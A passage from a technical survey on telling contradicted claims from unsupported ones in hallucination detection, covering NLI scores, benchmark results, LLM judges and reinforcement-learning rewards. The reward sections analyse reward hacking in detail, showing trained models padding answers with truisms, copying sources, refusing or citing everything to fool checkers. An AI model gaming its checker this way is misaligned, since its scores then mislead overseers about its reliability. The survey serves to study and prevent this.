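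To see where the conflicts go wrong, it helps to look at how Kaman uses the model's three probabilities. If *e* is the probability of entailment and *c* the probability of contradiction, then:

- belief = 10*e* / (10*e* + 10*c* + 2)
- disbelief = 10*c* / (10*e* + 10*c* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (10*e* + 10*c* + 2)

The three values add up to one. A confident "neutral" makes both *e* and *c* small, so most of the weight goes to uncertainty. Kaman gives the average belief and uncertainty for three groups of links, and the average disbelief follows from those:

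| Links | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Contradicted | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Baseless | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

The NLI model gave contradicted text higher support scores than baseless text, and its contradiction scores were no higher for the contradicted text. One reason may be that a sentence with one wrong detail can otherwise match the source closely.

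The way Kaman chose passages probably contributed too. Kaman split longer sources into chunks of up to 300 words and counted only the chunk with the highest *e* − *c*. A chunk that clearly contradicts the claim scores near −1 and an irrelevant one scores near 0, so this rule discards the contradiction and keeps the irrelevant text. Many of the sources fit into one chunk, so this can't be the whole explanation.

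Kaman also tested how well these values separate contradicted links from baseless ones once both are known to be faulty. The contradiction probability was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.582. Uncertainty reached 0.704, as did the neutral probability alone. Most faithfulness scores discard the neutral probability, which means they omit the best available signal of error type. That signal is still weak, since an AUROC of 0.704 means it would rank a contradicted link and a baseless one in the wrong order about three times in ten.

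Kaman suggests that a reviewer check high-disbelief links against the source and look elsewhere for evidence on high-uncertainty links. The averages support only the advice about uncertainty, because high disbelief was no more typical of contradicted links than of baseless ones.

Comparing a response with other responses from the same model works better for conflicts. SelfCheckGPT (2023) has the model write its response again several times and checks whether the new versions contradict the original. With ten new versions, its AUROC was about 0.73 on evident conflicts but below 0.63 on subtle baseless content, because a model often invents the same sort of detail every time. SelfCheckGPT also complements the NLI model. When Kaman added its evidence to a combination of the NLI model's verdicts and the generating model's own confidence, the AUROC on conflicts rose by 0.064.

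Both studies used RAGTruth's original labels, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors. The responses also come from 2023 models, whose mistakes may differ from those of current models.

### SciHal, where contradictions were easier

Results from SciHal 2025, a competition in checking scientific claims, suggest the opposite. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the claims came from answers by Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant, which bases each answer on up to 20 abstracts. Most of the claims were accurate enough that the organisers had an LLM insert errors of chosen types into 65 percent of them (two competing teams say 75 percent). Subject experts then labelled 38.7 percent of all the claims as entailment, 36.9 percent as contradiction and 24.4 percent as unverifiable.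 Only 35 percent had been left unaltered, so the experts must have judged some of the altered claims to be supported.

Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, fine-tuned a DeBERTa model that had already learned from five NLI datasets. Their results on 360 claims held back from the training data show both kinds of mistake:

| Correct label | Model: supported | Model: contradicted | Model: unverifiable | F1 |
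|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (134) | 106 | 15 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Contradicted (137) | 17 | 113 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Unverifiable (89) | 29 | 7 | 53 | 0.65 |

The model approved 33 percent of the unverifiable claims but only 12 percent of the contradicted ones. It rejected 180 faulty claims and correctly labelled 166 of them, or 92 percent, as unverifiable or contradicted.

Several differences from RAGTruth could explain why contradictions were easier here. An LLM wrote most of the errors on request, and the largest group of contradictions negates the source or swaps a term for its opposite. Such claims may contain the kinds of wording clues found in SNLI, which a model fine-tuned on the same data can learn. The unverifiable claims were also difficult, because 926 of the 1,111 in the dataset were on the same topic as the abstracts, which makes them similar to hard NEI. RAGTruth's baseless spans,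 by contrast, often introduce something the source doesn't mention, which a detector can flag without judging whether related evidence is sufficient.

The claims in this test were also easier than those in the competition's final test. In more than half of the training data, an expert and an LLM had independently chosen the same label, while the final test contained only claims on which they had disagreed. The DeBERTa model's average F1, weighted by label frequency, was 0.75 on the 360 claims, compared with 0.62 for the winning entry in the final test.

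The experts found the disputed claims difficult too. Li and colleagues had a second expert label 2,466 of them, and the two experts chose the same label only 55 percent of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.297). With one expert's labels as the answer key, the other expert's F1 is 0.62 for entailment, 0.53 for contradiction and 0.43 for unverifiable. When both experts rejected a claim, they agreed 73 percent of the time on whether it was contradicted or unverifiable.

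In the most common disagreement (485 cases), one expert considered a claim supported and the other considered it contradicted. This is surprising because annotators of ordinary NLI pairs rarely disagree that way. The cause seems to be SciHal's broad definition of contradiction, which includes "missing information" (a claim that omits an important condition) and "misinterpretation" (a claim that overstates its source or draws a flawed conclusion from it). These two types account for 282 of the 485 cases. For example, if a study finds that regular exercise combined with a healthy diet reduces heart disease, one reader may accept a claim that leaves out the diet and another may consider it misleading.

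### How definitions affect LLM judges

Prompted language models did poorly on SciHal. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on half of the final test data. GPT-4o had a weighted F1 of 0.43 with a majority vote over ten attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.49. Three small fine-tuned models voting together scored 0.60 and won the competition.

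Schopf and colleagues looked at claims containing information that the references didn't mention. The experts had labelled some of these "contradiction" and others "unverifiable", even where their written justifications were almost identical. Under the definitions in the prompt, such claims were unverifiable, so an LLM that followed it lost points whenever the experts had chosen "contradiction". Fine-tuned models could learn the experts' habits from the training data, including the inconsistent ones, so the small models' higher scores don't show that they were better at judging evidence.

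Splitting claims into parts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.49 to 0.44 for a similar reason. The model rejected a whole claim if one part had no support, which is correct under the strict definition, but the experts often accepted a claim that was right in general and had an unsupported detail.

Galimzianova and colleagues prompted Qwen3 8B with a narrower definition of contradiction than the one in the competition's guidelines. They told it to answer "contradiction" only if a reference gave a different number, entity or relation, and "unverifiable" for anything else that wasn't fully supported. One claim was that all water sources are probably contaminated with antibiotics at harmful levels, but the references covered only engineered water systems. The official label was contradiction, because the claim overgeneralised. It should have been unverifiable under the prompt's definition. Qwen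 and the fine-tuned DeBERTa both answered "entailment", which is wrong under either definition.

Overgeneralisation repeatedly causes confusion between unsupported and contradicted claims. SciHal's guidelines count it as a contradiction, but Yu and colleagues labelled an overgeneralised claim about the common route to Syria baseless. A checker trained on one dataset and tested on the other would lose points on such claims even if it compared them with the source correctly.

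Definitions can't explain Qwen3 8B's other mistakes. It was wrong on 43.4 percent of a similar set of development claims, and most often confused contradiction with entailment. Some of these errors may have occurred because each prompt included only two references and Galimzianova and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

An LLM can follow a dataset's conventions more closely if it first chooses a specific type of error. In *A.M.P at SciHal2025*, Le and Dang (2025) gave their models explanations of the labels and worked examples, asked for one of SciHal's eight detailed labels, and converted the answer to one of the three main ones. This worked better than asking for the main label directly, and Li and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.56 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detailed labels probably helped by making clear what the organisers mean by contradiction. A model that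 chooses "missing information" doesn't need to know that SciHal counts this as contradiction, because the conversion assigns the main label.

RAGTruth's prompts define both conflict and baseless information but ask for a single list of faulty spans, so the judge doesn't have to tell the two apart. For venue descriptions, the prompts also define null as unknown rather than "no", which brings the judge into line with the annotators on empty fields. *LLMPEDIA* has a similar rule that evidence never counts as refutation if it doesn't mention the subject.

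### Requiring evidence for a contradiction

Yu and colleagues built a judge, also called RT4CHART, that must give a passage from the source for every claim it labels contradicted and none for a claim it labels baseless. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM splits the response into claims without seeing the source.
2. It compares each claim with overlapping chunks of 25 sentences. One contradicting chunk makes the provisional label "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting chunk makes it "supported", and if there is neither, the label is "baseless".
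3. It checks the claim again against the whole source. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt includes that chunk as a hint.
4. One contradicted claim makes the whole response contradicted. If there is none, one baseless claim makes it baseless.

The third step lets the judge combine evidence from different chunks. On the 2,675 re-annotated responses, it raised the F1 for detecting baseless content by 0.205. The two-way F1, for detecting any error, stayed at 0.845 and so did not show this improvement.

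The same comparison shows how much better the judge is at noticing an error than at identifying a contradiction. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the full procedure flagged 92.0 percent of the faulty responses. The table compares how well the full procedure and a single prompt to the same model identified the responses that contained a contradiction.

| Method | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % |
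|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 42.0 | 27.5 | 33.2 |
| Four-step procedure | 62.9 | 40.9 | 49.6 |

The four-step procedure reported a contradiction in only two fifths of the responses that had one. It probably flagged many of the others as baseless, since it missed few faulty responses altogether. An editor who relied on its labels would often search for new evidence when the source already had the correct answer.

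Requiring the judge to quote evidence lets a reviewer check its verdict, but the quoted passages are often imprecise. For correctly identified contradictions, Yu and colleagues compared the judge's quotations with the text that people had marked as refuting the claim. The overlap had an F1 of 54.8 percent with the four-step procedure and 35.7 percent with the single prompt. Yu and colleagues also note that their judge can miss changes in certainty, as when a response presents a tentative statement as definite. Such changes were common among the errors that RAGTruth's annotators had overlooked, so people and models seem to share this weakness.

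Some other checkers can't tell the two errors apart even when researchers convert their output to three labels. Vectara, a commercial checker, returns a single consistency score. For the comparison with RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues treated every low Vectara score as a contradiction and every high inconsistency score from SelfCheckGPT as missing support. Each system has only one way to reject a response, so neither label indicates the type of error.

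### Results for newer models

A stronger model isn't always a more discriminating judge. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive open model, and changed nothing else. The F1 for detecting any error rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on the 408 responses of RAGTruth++. On their own larger set, it fell from 0.845 to 0.795, with recall at 99.2 percent and precision at 66.3 percent.

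Yu and colleagues describe the performance as broadly stable, but their figures imply that roughly 60 percent of the responses in the larger set contain an error and that GLM-4.7 flagged about nine in ten. A judge that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 0.75. Either GLM-4.7 rejected many acceptable responses, or it found real errors that the re-annotation had also missed. Only another round of human checking could show which. The published results also don't separate the two types of error for this model.

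*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, comes closer to testing the distinction with a recent model. In one of its tasks, models are given only sentences that annotators have already marked as hallucinated and must name the type of each, so the task tests classification separately from detection. The models tested include a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The benchmark scores this task with macro-F1 and micro-F1, which each combine all the types into one number, so a model could score well and still often confuse two of them.

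None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Those models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o mini or Qwen3 8B, but testing this would require naturally occurring errors, reliably labeled as unsupported or contradicted, and a separate score for each type.

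## Training a model on the verdicts

Researchers also use checkers' verdicts to train the models that write the text. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes several answers to a prompt, the checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for all the answers to that prompt. Many researchers add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the model's output is from what the original model would have written.

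Treating contradicted and unsupported claims alike makes a checker's measurements of a model less informative, and it also changes what the model writes if the checker's verdicts are used as the training reward.

### When a claim is worth stating

Let *p*ₛ, *p*ₙ and *p*꜀ be the chances that the checker will find a claim supported, unsupported or contradicted, and let *w*ₛ, *w*ₙ and *w*꜀ be the rewards for those verdicts. If leaving the claim out earns *w*₀, stating it raises the expected reward when

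*p*ₛ*w*ₛ + *p*ₙ*w*ₙ + *p*꜀*w*꜀ > *w*₀

Training reinforces outputs that received more reward, so the model gradually learns to write claims that pass the test and omit those that fail it, without having to calculate this sum.

Suppose a model describes a restaurant from memory and the checker searches the web for evidence. The table shows the expected reward for three invented claims when a supported claim earns 1 and an omitted one earns 0.

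| Claim | *p*ₛ | *p*ₙ | *p*꜀ | Both errors cost 1 | Only contradiction costs 1 | Unsupported costs 0.5, contradicted costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It serves food" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| "It closes at 22:00" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| "The chef learned to cook from an aunt" | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | −0.92 | 0.02 | −0.45 |

The truism scores highest under every scheme, so a model can always raise its score by stating the obvious. If only contradictions are penalized, the model also gains by including the story about the aunt, because hardly any web page would contradict it. Adding a smaller penalty for unsupported claims removes that incentive, but it also discourages true claims that the checker can't confirm.

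Many rewards use the share of supported claims instead of a sum. If *S* of an answer's *n* claims are supported, adding a claim raises the expected share only if its probability of being supported, *p*ₛ, is greater than *S*/*n*. When nine of ten claims are supported, adding a claim with an 85 percent chance of support lowers the expected score, while adding a truism raises it. VeriScore is less strict because it also rewards length, up to a typical number of claims *K*. For an answer with fewer than *K* supported claims, its formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + *K*), so a new claim raises the expected score if *p*ₛ is more than half the current score.

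A reward can also depend on the whole answer. For example, it can be 1 if the checker finds no contradiction anywhere and 0 otherwise. If the claims' risks of contradiction are independent, the chance of passing is the product of (1 − *p*꜀) over all the claims. An answer with 20 claims, each with a 5 percent risk, passes only 36 percent of the time. Adding a claim can't raise that chance, so neither truisms nor useful information increases the expected reward. A claim that no document could contradict leaves the chance unchanged. Once an answer contains one contradiction, further ones don't lower the reward.

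### Rewarding the share of supported claims

An early example is *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, in which Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a summarization model using an entailment model's judgments as the reward, which requires no human-written summary for comparison. They warned that better consistency might make summaries less informative or more extractive (copying more from the article). The inequality predicts both effects, because vague sentences and copied ones are the most likely to be supported.

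Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore's verdicts to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The checker found many supported claims, but few of them were about Wildes.

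Their reward has three parts. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims are supported, then

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

where *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. The table shows what happened when they trained with different parts, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

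| Parts of the reward | Precision, % | Supported claims | Other claims | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

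The combination of precision and detail looks best by the checker alone, with the highest precision and many more supported claims than the original model. But GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9 percent of the time. The researchers found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both the precision and the number of supported claims.

The researchers had expected a reward for precision to produce short answers, but rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims. This may be because they added 1 to the formula's denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which lowers the reward most for very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is correct, receives a reward of 0.5, while an answer with 50 claims, all correct, receives 0.98. The study has no human evaluation, and VeriScore supplied both the reward and the precision figures, although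 it ran on different language models in training and testing.

When the model has source passages in front of it, copying is the easiest way to earn the reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write the share of supported sentences as

*R* = *s*ₐ + ρ(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

where ρ is the share of copied sentences, *s*꜀ is the support rate for copied sentences and *s*ₐ is the rate for sentences the model wrote itself. In RAGTruth's responses, the human annotators had marked errors in 12.2 percent of the models' own sentences and 1.9 percent of the copied ones. At those rates, a model that went from copying nothing to copying everything would gain about ten points without getting any better at writing supported sentences.

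They trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. They also tried two common defences, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. In the table, a sentence is vacuous if the checker would accept it from the question alone, and exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copied text, % | Words | Vacuous, % | Refusals, % | Exact match, % |
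|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The reward rose and exact match fell in every case. Each defence suppressed copying and led to more empty sentences and refusals.

Pham and colleagues propose giving credit to individual sentences instead. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence the model produced for that question. Across four models and five datasets, the error rate in the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38 percent, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46 percent. Contradicted and unsupported sentences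 both get zero credit, so the method doesn't teach the model to distinguish the two errors.

### Rewarding answers without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, penalise only contradictions. Their method, Binary RAR (for retrieval-augmented reward), scores each answer in three steps:

1. It searches up to ten web pages, saved in advance for each prompt, and picks the eight passages that best match the answer.
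2. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together.
3. The reward is 0 if the language model finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

Qwen3-32B is explicitly instructed to give a 1 to answers with information that the documents don't contain, as long as nothing in the answer conflicts with the documents. Unsupported claims therefore don't lower the score.

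The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with VeriScore. The table shows the share of claims in long answers that counted as hallucinations, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and the AlpacaEval score. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to general requests with those of a reference model.

| Reward | Long-form hallucination, % | Wrong short answers, % | AlpacaEval |
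|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

On long answers, Binary RAR did only slightly better than VeriScore, but it barely changed the model's AlpacaEval score, while VeriScore lowered it by 12.5 points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gap on long answers was wider, at 37.7 percent against 46.9.

In the biographies, the improvement came from making fewer incorrect claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the about 16 claims the model dropped per biography were ones that had counted as errors.

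This result is surprising because training penalised only contradictions, while the hallucination rate counts every claim that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. The evaluation prompt has separate labels for "contradicted" and "inconclusive" claims, but the published rate combines them.

One explanation is that the model can't predict which of its guesses a document will contradict. A web page may give a different birthplace from the one the model invented, or it may not mention a birthplace at all. A model that stops guessing to avoid contradicted claims also avoids inconclusive ones. If this is right, the reward should work well for dates, places and jobs, which pages about a person often give, and less well for details like the chef's aunt. Counting contradicted and inconclusive claims separately before and after training would test this explanation.

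The model also learned to answer "I don't know", which always passes because it can't contradict anything. On PopQA, a set of short questions about famous and obscure subjects, it declined to answer 55.2 percent of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent, while correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it declined 27.5 percent of the time, and wrong answers fell from 50.0 to 28.3 percent. When the researchers told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before on both sets, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

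Binary RAR did so little damage to the model's other skills partly because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any test of general ability. But the VeriScore model ended up 23 percent below the original on AlpacaEval, so either they applied the rule differently to that model or the checkpoints were too far apart for them to catch the drop.

Both rewards have become reference points for later work. *Only Say What You Know* uses them as its two reinforcement-learning baselines.

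### Separating the label from whole-answer scoring

Binary RAR differs from VeriScore both in the error it penalises and in how it combines claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested two rewards that fall in between:

| Reward | What counts as an error | How the claims combine | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | any claim not supported | share of claims | irrelevant or trivially true statements |
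| Conflict-only VeriScore | contradicted claims | share of claims | less relevant but correct statements |
| Binary VeriScore | any claim not supported | 1 if VeriScore reaches 0.5, otherwise 0 | sensitive to style, lower quality |
| Binary RAR | contradicted claims | 1 if there is no contradiction, otherwise 0 | quality mostly unchanged |

Conflict-only VeriScore is the most informative comparison because it penalises the same error as Binary RAR but scores the share of claims that are uncontradicted. It lowered AlpacaEval scores, so changing the label isn't enough to prevent padding. Adding a safe claim raises the share whenever (1 − *p*꜀) is above its current value, so irrelevant facts improve a flawed answer's score. Under whole-answer scoring, a flawed answer earns 0 however many safe facts surround the error.

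None of these methods rewards a whole answer only when every claim is supported. Binary VeriScore comes closest, but an answer can pass it with many unsupported claims. A strict version would probably teach the model very little. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims would pass about 1 percent of the time. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, and about nine in ten groups of eight would contain no passing answer. If the reward instead failed only answers with a contradicted claim, and each claim had a 5 percent chance of being contradicted, about 97 percent of groups would contain both passes and failures. Penalising only contradictions may therefore help in practice by making whole-answer scoring possible.

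Models can exploit whole-answer scoring, too, by writing less. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model earned high rewards by giving short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The reward never favours a longer answer, so only the KL penalty keeps the answers informative. It's unclear which setting produced the main results, because the training description lists the lower value, 0.001, for Qwen3-8B.

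When a checker overlooks some kinds of addition, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to make them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, on a task where they could calculate the true score exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. One flawed checker tested whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision, but ignored any irrelevant reasons cited alongside them. The model learned to cite almost everything. In one case, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact checker raised the true score to 0.871.

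They also found a way to predict such failures before training. They gave each checker pairs of texts of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The checker that ignored irrelevant reasons preferred the worse text in 20.8 percent of pairs. A similar test for a faithfulness checker could pair an accurate answer with versions that add a truism, an invented detail or a contradiction.

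### Different rewards for the two errors

Some rewards group unsupported and contradicted claims with other errors. In *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a judge checks whether a search agent's reasoning is faithful to what it has just retrieved, and gives the same negative verdict for ignored evidence, contradictions and unsupported claims. Training on this and related checks improved faithfulness to retrieved information by around 14 percent and made the final answers more accurate.

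In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score each sentence of a model's reasoning as 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. They add the average score to a reward for the final answer. Neutral sentences get 0 partly because many sentences in reasoning, such as "Wait", make no claim. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better reasoning with both Qwen2.5 and Llama models.

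Because neutral sentences score zero, a model can shrink the average penalty for a contradiction by writing filler. One contradicted sentence alone averages −1, but adding nine neutral sentences brings the average to −0.1. Li and Ng also adjust the training signal for individual sentences. If an answer did better than its group, training reinforces its entailed sentences and discourages its contradicted ones. Neutral sentences get the same signal as the whole answer, so an invented detail in a successful answer becomes more likely.

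*FARCA* (2026) uses a continuous scale. Its verifier gives each fact a support score *h* between 0 and 1, and the reward is 2*h* − 1, with negative values for contradiction and zero for neutral. This works only if the verifier returns about 0.5 when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the fact. An ordinary entailment probability would be close to 0 in that case, as in SummaC's example of a sentence that scored 0.04. The formula would turn that score into a reward of −0.92, almost the full penalty for a contradiction.

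*FARCA* also guards against checkers that judge a claim without using the evidence. It removes the key evidence and scores the claim again. If the score barely changes, the method treats the original judgment as less reliable.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, weight all three NLI probabilities, but they use the result to guide a search and not to train the writer. Qwen2.5-7B explores several ways of continuing an answer, and the method favours those with the highest reward. For an answer with *L* sentences *u* and a set of evidence snippets *e*:

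*R* = (1/*L*) × Σ maxₑ [*w*ₛP(entailment) + *w*ₙP(neutral) + *w*꜀P(contradiction)]

The weights penalize contradiction heavily, but taking the maximum score can cancel the penalty. Suppose the weights are 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −5 for contradiction. A snippet that contradicts the sentence with a probability of 0.95 and entails it with a probability of 0.02 scores −4.73. An irrelevant snippet, with probabilities of 0.01 for both, scores −0.04. The formula keeps the higher score, so a single irrelevant snippet removes the penalty and gives a contradicted sentence the same score as an unsupported one.

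The method achieved the best average exact match across six question-answering datasets, at 37.1 percent. That figure also reflects a new way of choosing passages, so it doesn't show how much the NLI reward contributed. The same NLI model, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, supplied the reward and measured the rate of contradictions, so that rate is a weak test of faithfulness.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

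A common reward for short questions gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), so it should answer when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 percent when λ = 1 and 75 percent when λ = 3.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this threshold on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with grade-school mathematics problems. The model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so it should stop answering if λ exceeds about 2.3. It kept answering with λ at about 3, but with λ at about 9 it learned to say "I don't know" to nearly every problem, even though all the problems had answers and it could solve most of them. The model's accuracy may have improved enough during training to keep it answering at λ = 3, as happened in their other experiments,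 but they ran no control for this one.

Using the same penalty for every question is crude because the right threshold depends on the chance of success, which varies between questions. *CalibraRL* (2026) therefore penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones and adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. It improved precision and truthfulness over the earlier method TruthRL on three question-answering benchmarks.

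Whether "unknown" is the right answer also depends on whose knowledge counts. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, divided into four cases:

| The model knows the answer | The retrieved text contains it | Preferred answer | Among the rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the correct answer | "I don't know" |
| yes | no | the correct answer | "I don't know", errors taken from the text |
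| no | yes | the correct answer | "I don't know", wrong answers |
| no | no | "I don't know" | wrong answers and the correct answer |

In the last case, even the correct answer is rejected, because the model could reach it only by luck. In the second case, training rewards a claim that is true but unsupported by the text. That is sensible for a general assistant, but it would teach a summarizer to add facts from memory.

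*GRACE* (2026) trains models to answer from the retrieved evidence or to refuse if that evidence is insufficient. It beat its baselines on the combination of correct answers and reliable refusals, but training requires annotations that identify the key evidence for each question.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that ordinary reasoning training made models' answers more accurate but made the models worse at declining unanswerable questions. Questions with too little evidence or false assumptions were among the hardest.

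The training examples have to actually lack information needed to answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) teaches models to abstain using a single problem that omits a necessary fact. When the missing sentence was restored and nothing else changed, the training no longer increased abstention on unanswerable problems.

### Saying which of the two applies

The answer "I don't know" leaves unclear whether the source contradicts a claim or doesn't address it. No study appears to have rewarded a writing model for making that distinction in its answers, although several come close.

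*Veri-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a claim verifier, with separate labels for support, refutation and not enough information. It rewards both the correct label and the retrieval of the right evidence, partly to guard against lucky guesses. The training doesn't cover what a model should do with doubtful claims in its own writing.

Shin and colleagues measure how far a model's own knowledge conflicts with the retrieved text and use that measure in training, but the model still has only one way to abstain. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) describes a system that gives its reason for abstaining, either conflicting or insufficient evidence. When it was right to abstain, it mislabelled 14.3 percent of the conflicting cases as insufficient and 18.7 percent of the insufficient cases as conflicting. These figures are encouraging, but a conflict here means that pieces of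 evidence disagree with one another, not that a source contradicts a claim.

Some evidence suggests that a model can handle missing information well and still handle contradictions badly. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave language models tax cases with facts either removed or contradicted. When asked to calculate the tax, the models abstained if facts were missing, but they ignored contradictions and returned the original answer 63 to 76 percent of the time. When asked to look for problems instead, the same models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictory cases. They could often detect a contradiction but didn't act on it while solving the problem, so training would need to include cases with contradicted facts as well as cases with missing ones.

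A reward for naming the right error would also have to account for one answer being easier to confirm than the other. When a model answers "the source says otherwise," it can quote the passage, and the checker needs to read only that. To confirm "the source doesn't say," the checker has to establish that nothing in the whole source settles the matter. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a similar imbalance with computer programs. Their models could call a program buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm, or call it correct, which the reward accepted without a test.

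If the reward is *b* for the unchecked verdict and *r* for a confirmed bug, a model that finds a valid failing input with probability *p* does better by looking for one when *pr* > *b*. Both code models trained slightly below this threshold stopped reporting bugs almost entirely. By analogy, suppose a checker gives a reward of 0.6 for answering "unsupported", without verifying the answer, and 1 for a valid quotation. A model that finds the contradicting passage half the time averages 0.5 by looking for it and 0.6 by answering "unsupported", so it would learn to report contradicted claims as unsupported.

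Rewarding quotations much more heavily would create the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models classified only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. When *pr* was twice *b*, they did about as well as before training. The equivalent mistake in grounded writing would be to report a contradiction when the source doesn't address the claim.

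Training examples with known labels avoid this problem because the trainer can check both answers. For example, the trainer can reward "the record doesn't say" when a restaurant record's WiFi field is empty and withhold the reward when the field contains "no". Bottman and Oblomkov tried a comparable reward on a logic task in which a checker could confirm either verdict. When only confirmed verdicts were rewarded, the model gave the honest verdict in at least 90 percent of the relevant cases throughout training.

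## What an overseer can conclude from a verdict

A trainer who knows the right labels can check every verdict, but an editor, doctor or program supervising a model's text usually has only the checker's label and must judge from it how likely the claim is to be faulty. That likelihood depends on the checker's error rates, how common faulty claims are, and what evidence the checker read.

### Why most contradiction alarms can be false

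Suppose a checker labels 1,000 claims, of which 900 are supported, 80 are unsupported and 20 are contradicted. The error rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Correct label | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported | Checker: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (900) | 855 | 18 | 27 |
| Unsupported (80) | 12 | 60 | 8 |
| Contradicted (20) | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| All (1,000) | 869 | 82 | 49 |

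The checker labels 92.9 percent of the claims correctly, but only 14 of its 49 contradiction alarms (29 percent) are correct. It labels 3 percent of supported claims as contradicted, and there are so many supported claims that they account for 27 of the 35 false alarms.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let πₛ, πₙ and π꜀ be the shares of claims that are supported, unsupported and contradicted, and let *q*ₛ, *q*ₙ and *q*꜀ be the chances that the checker labels each kind "contradicted". Then:

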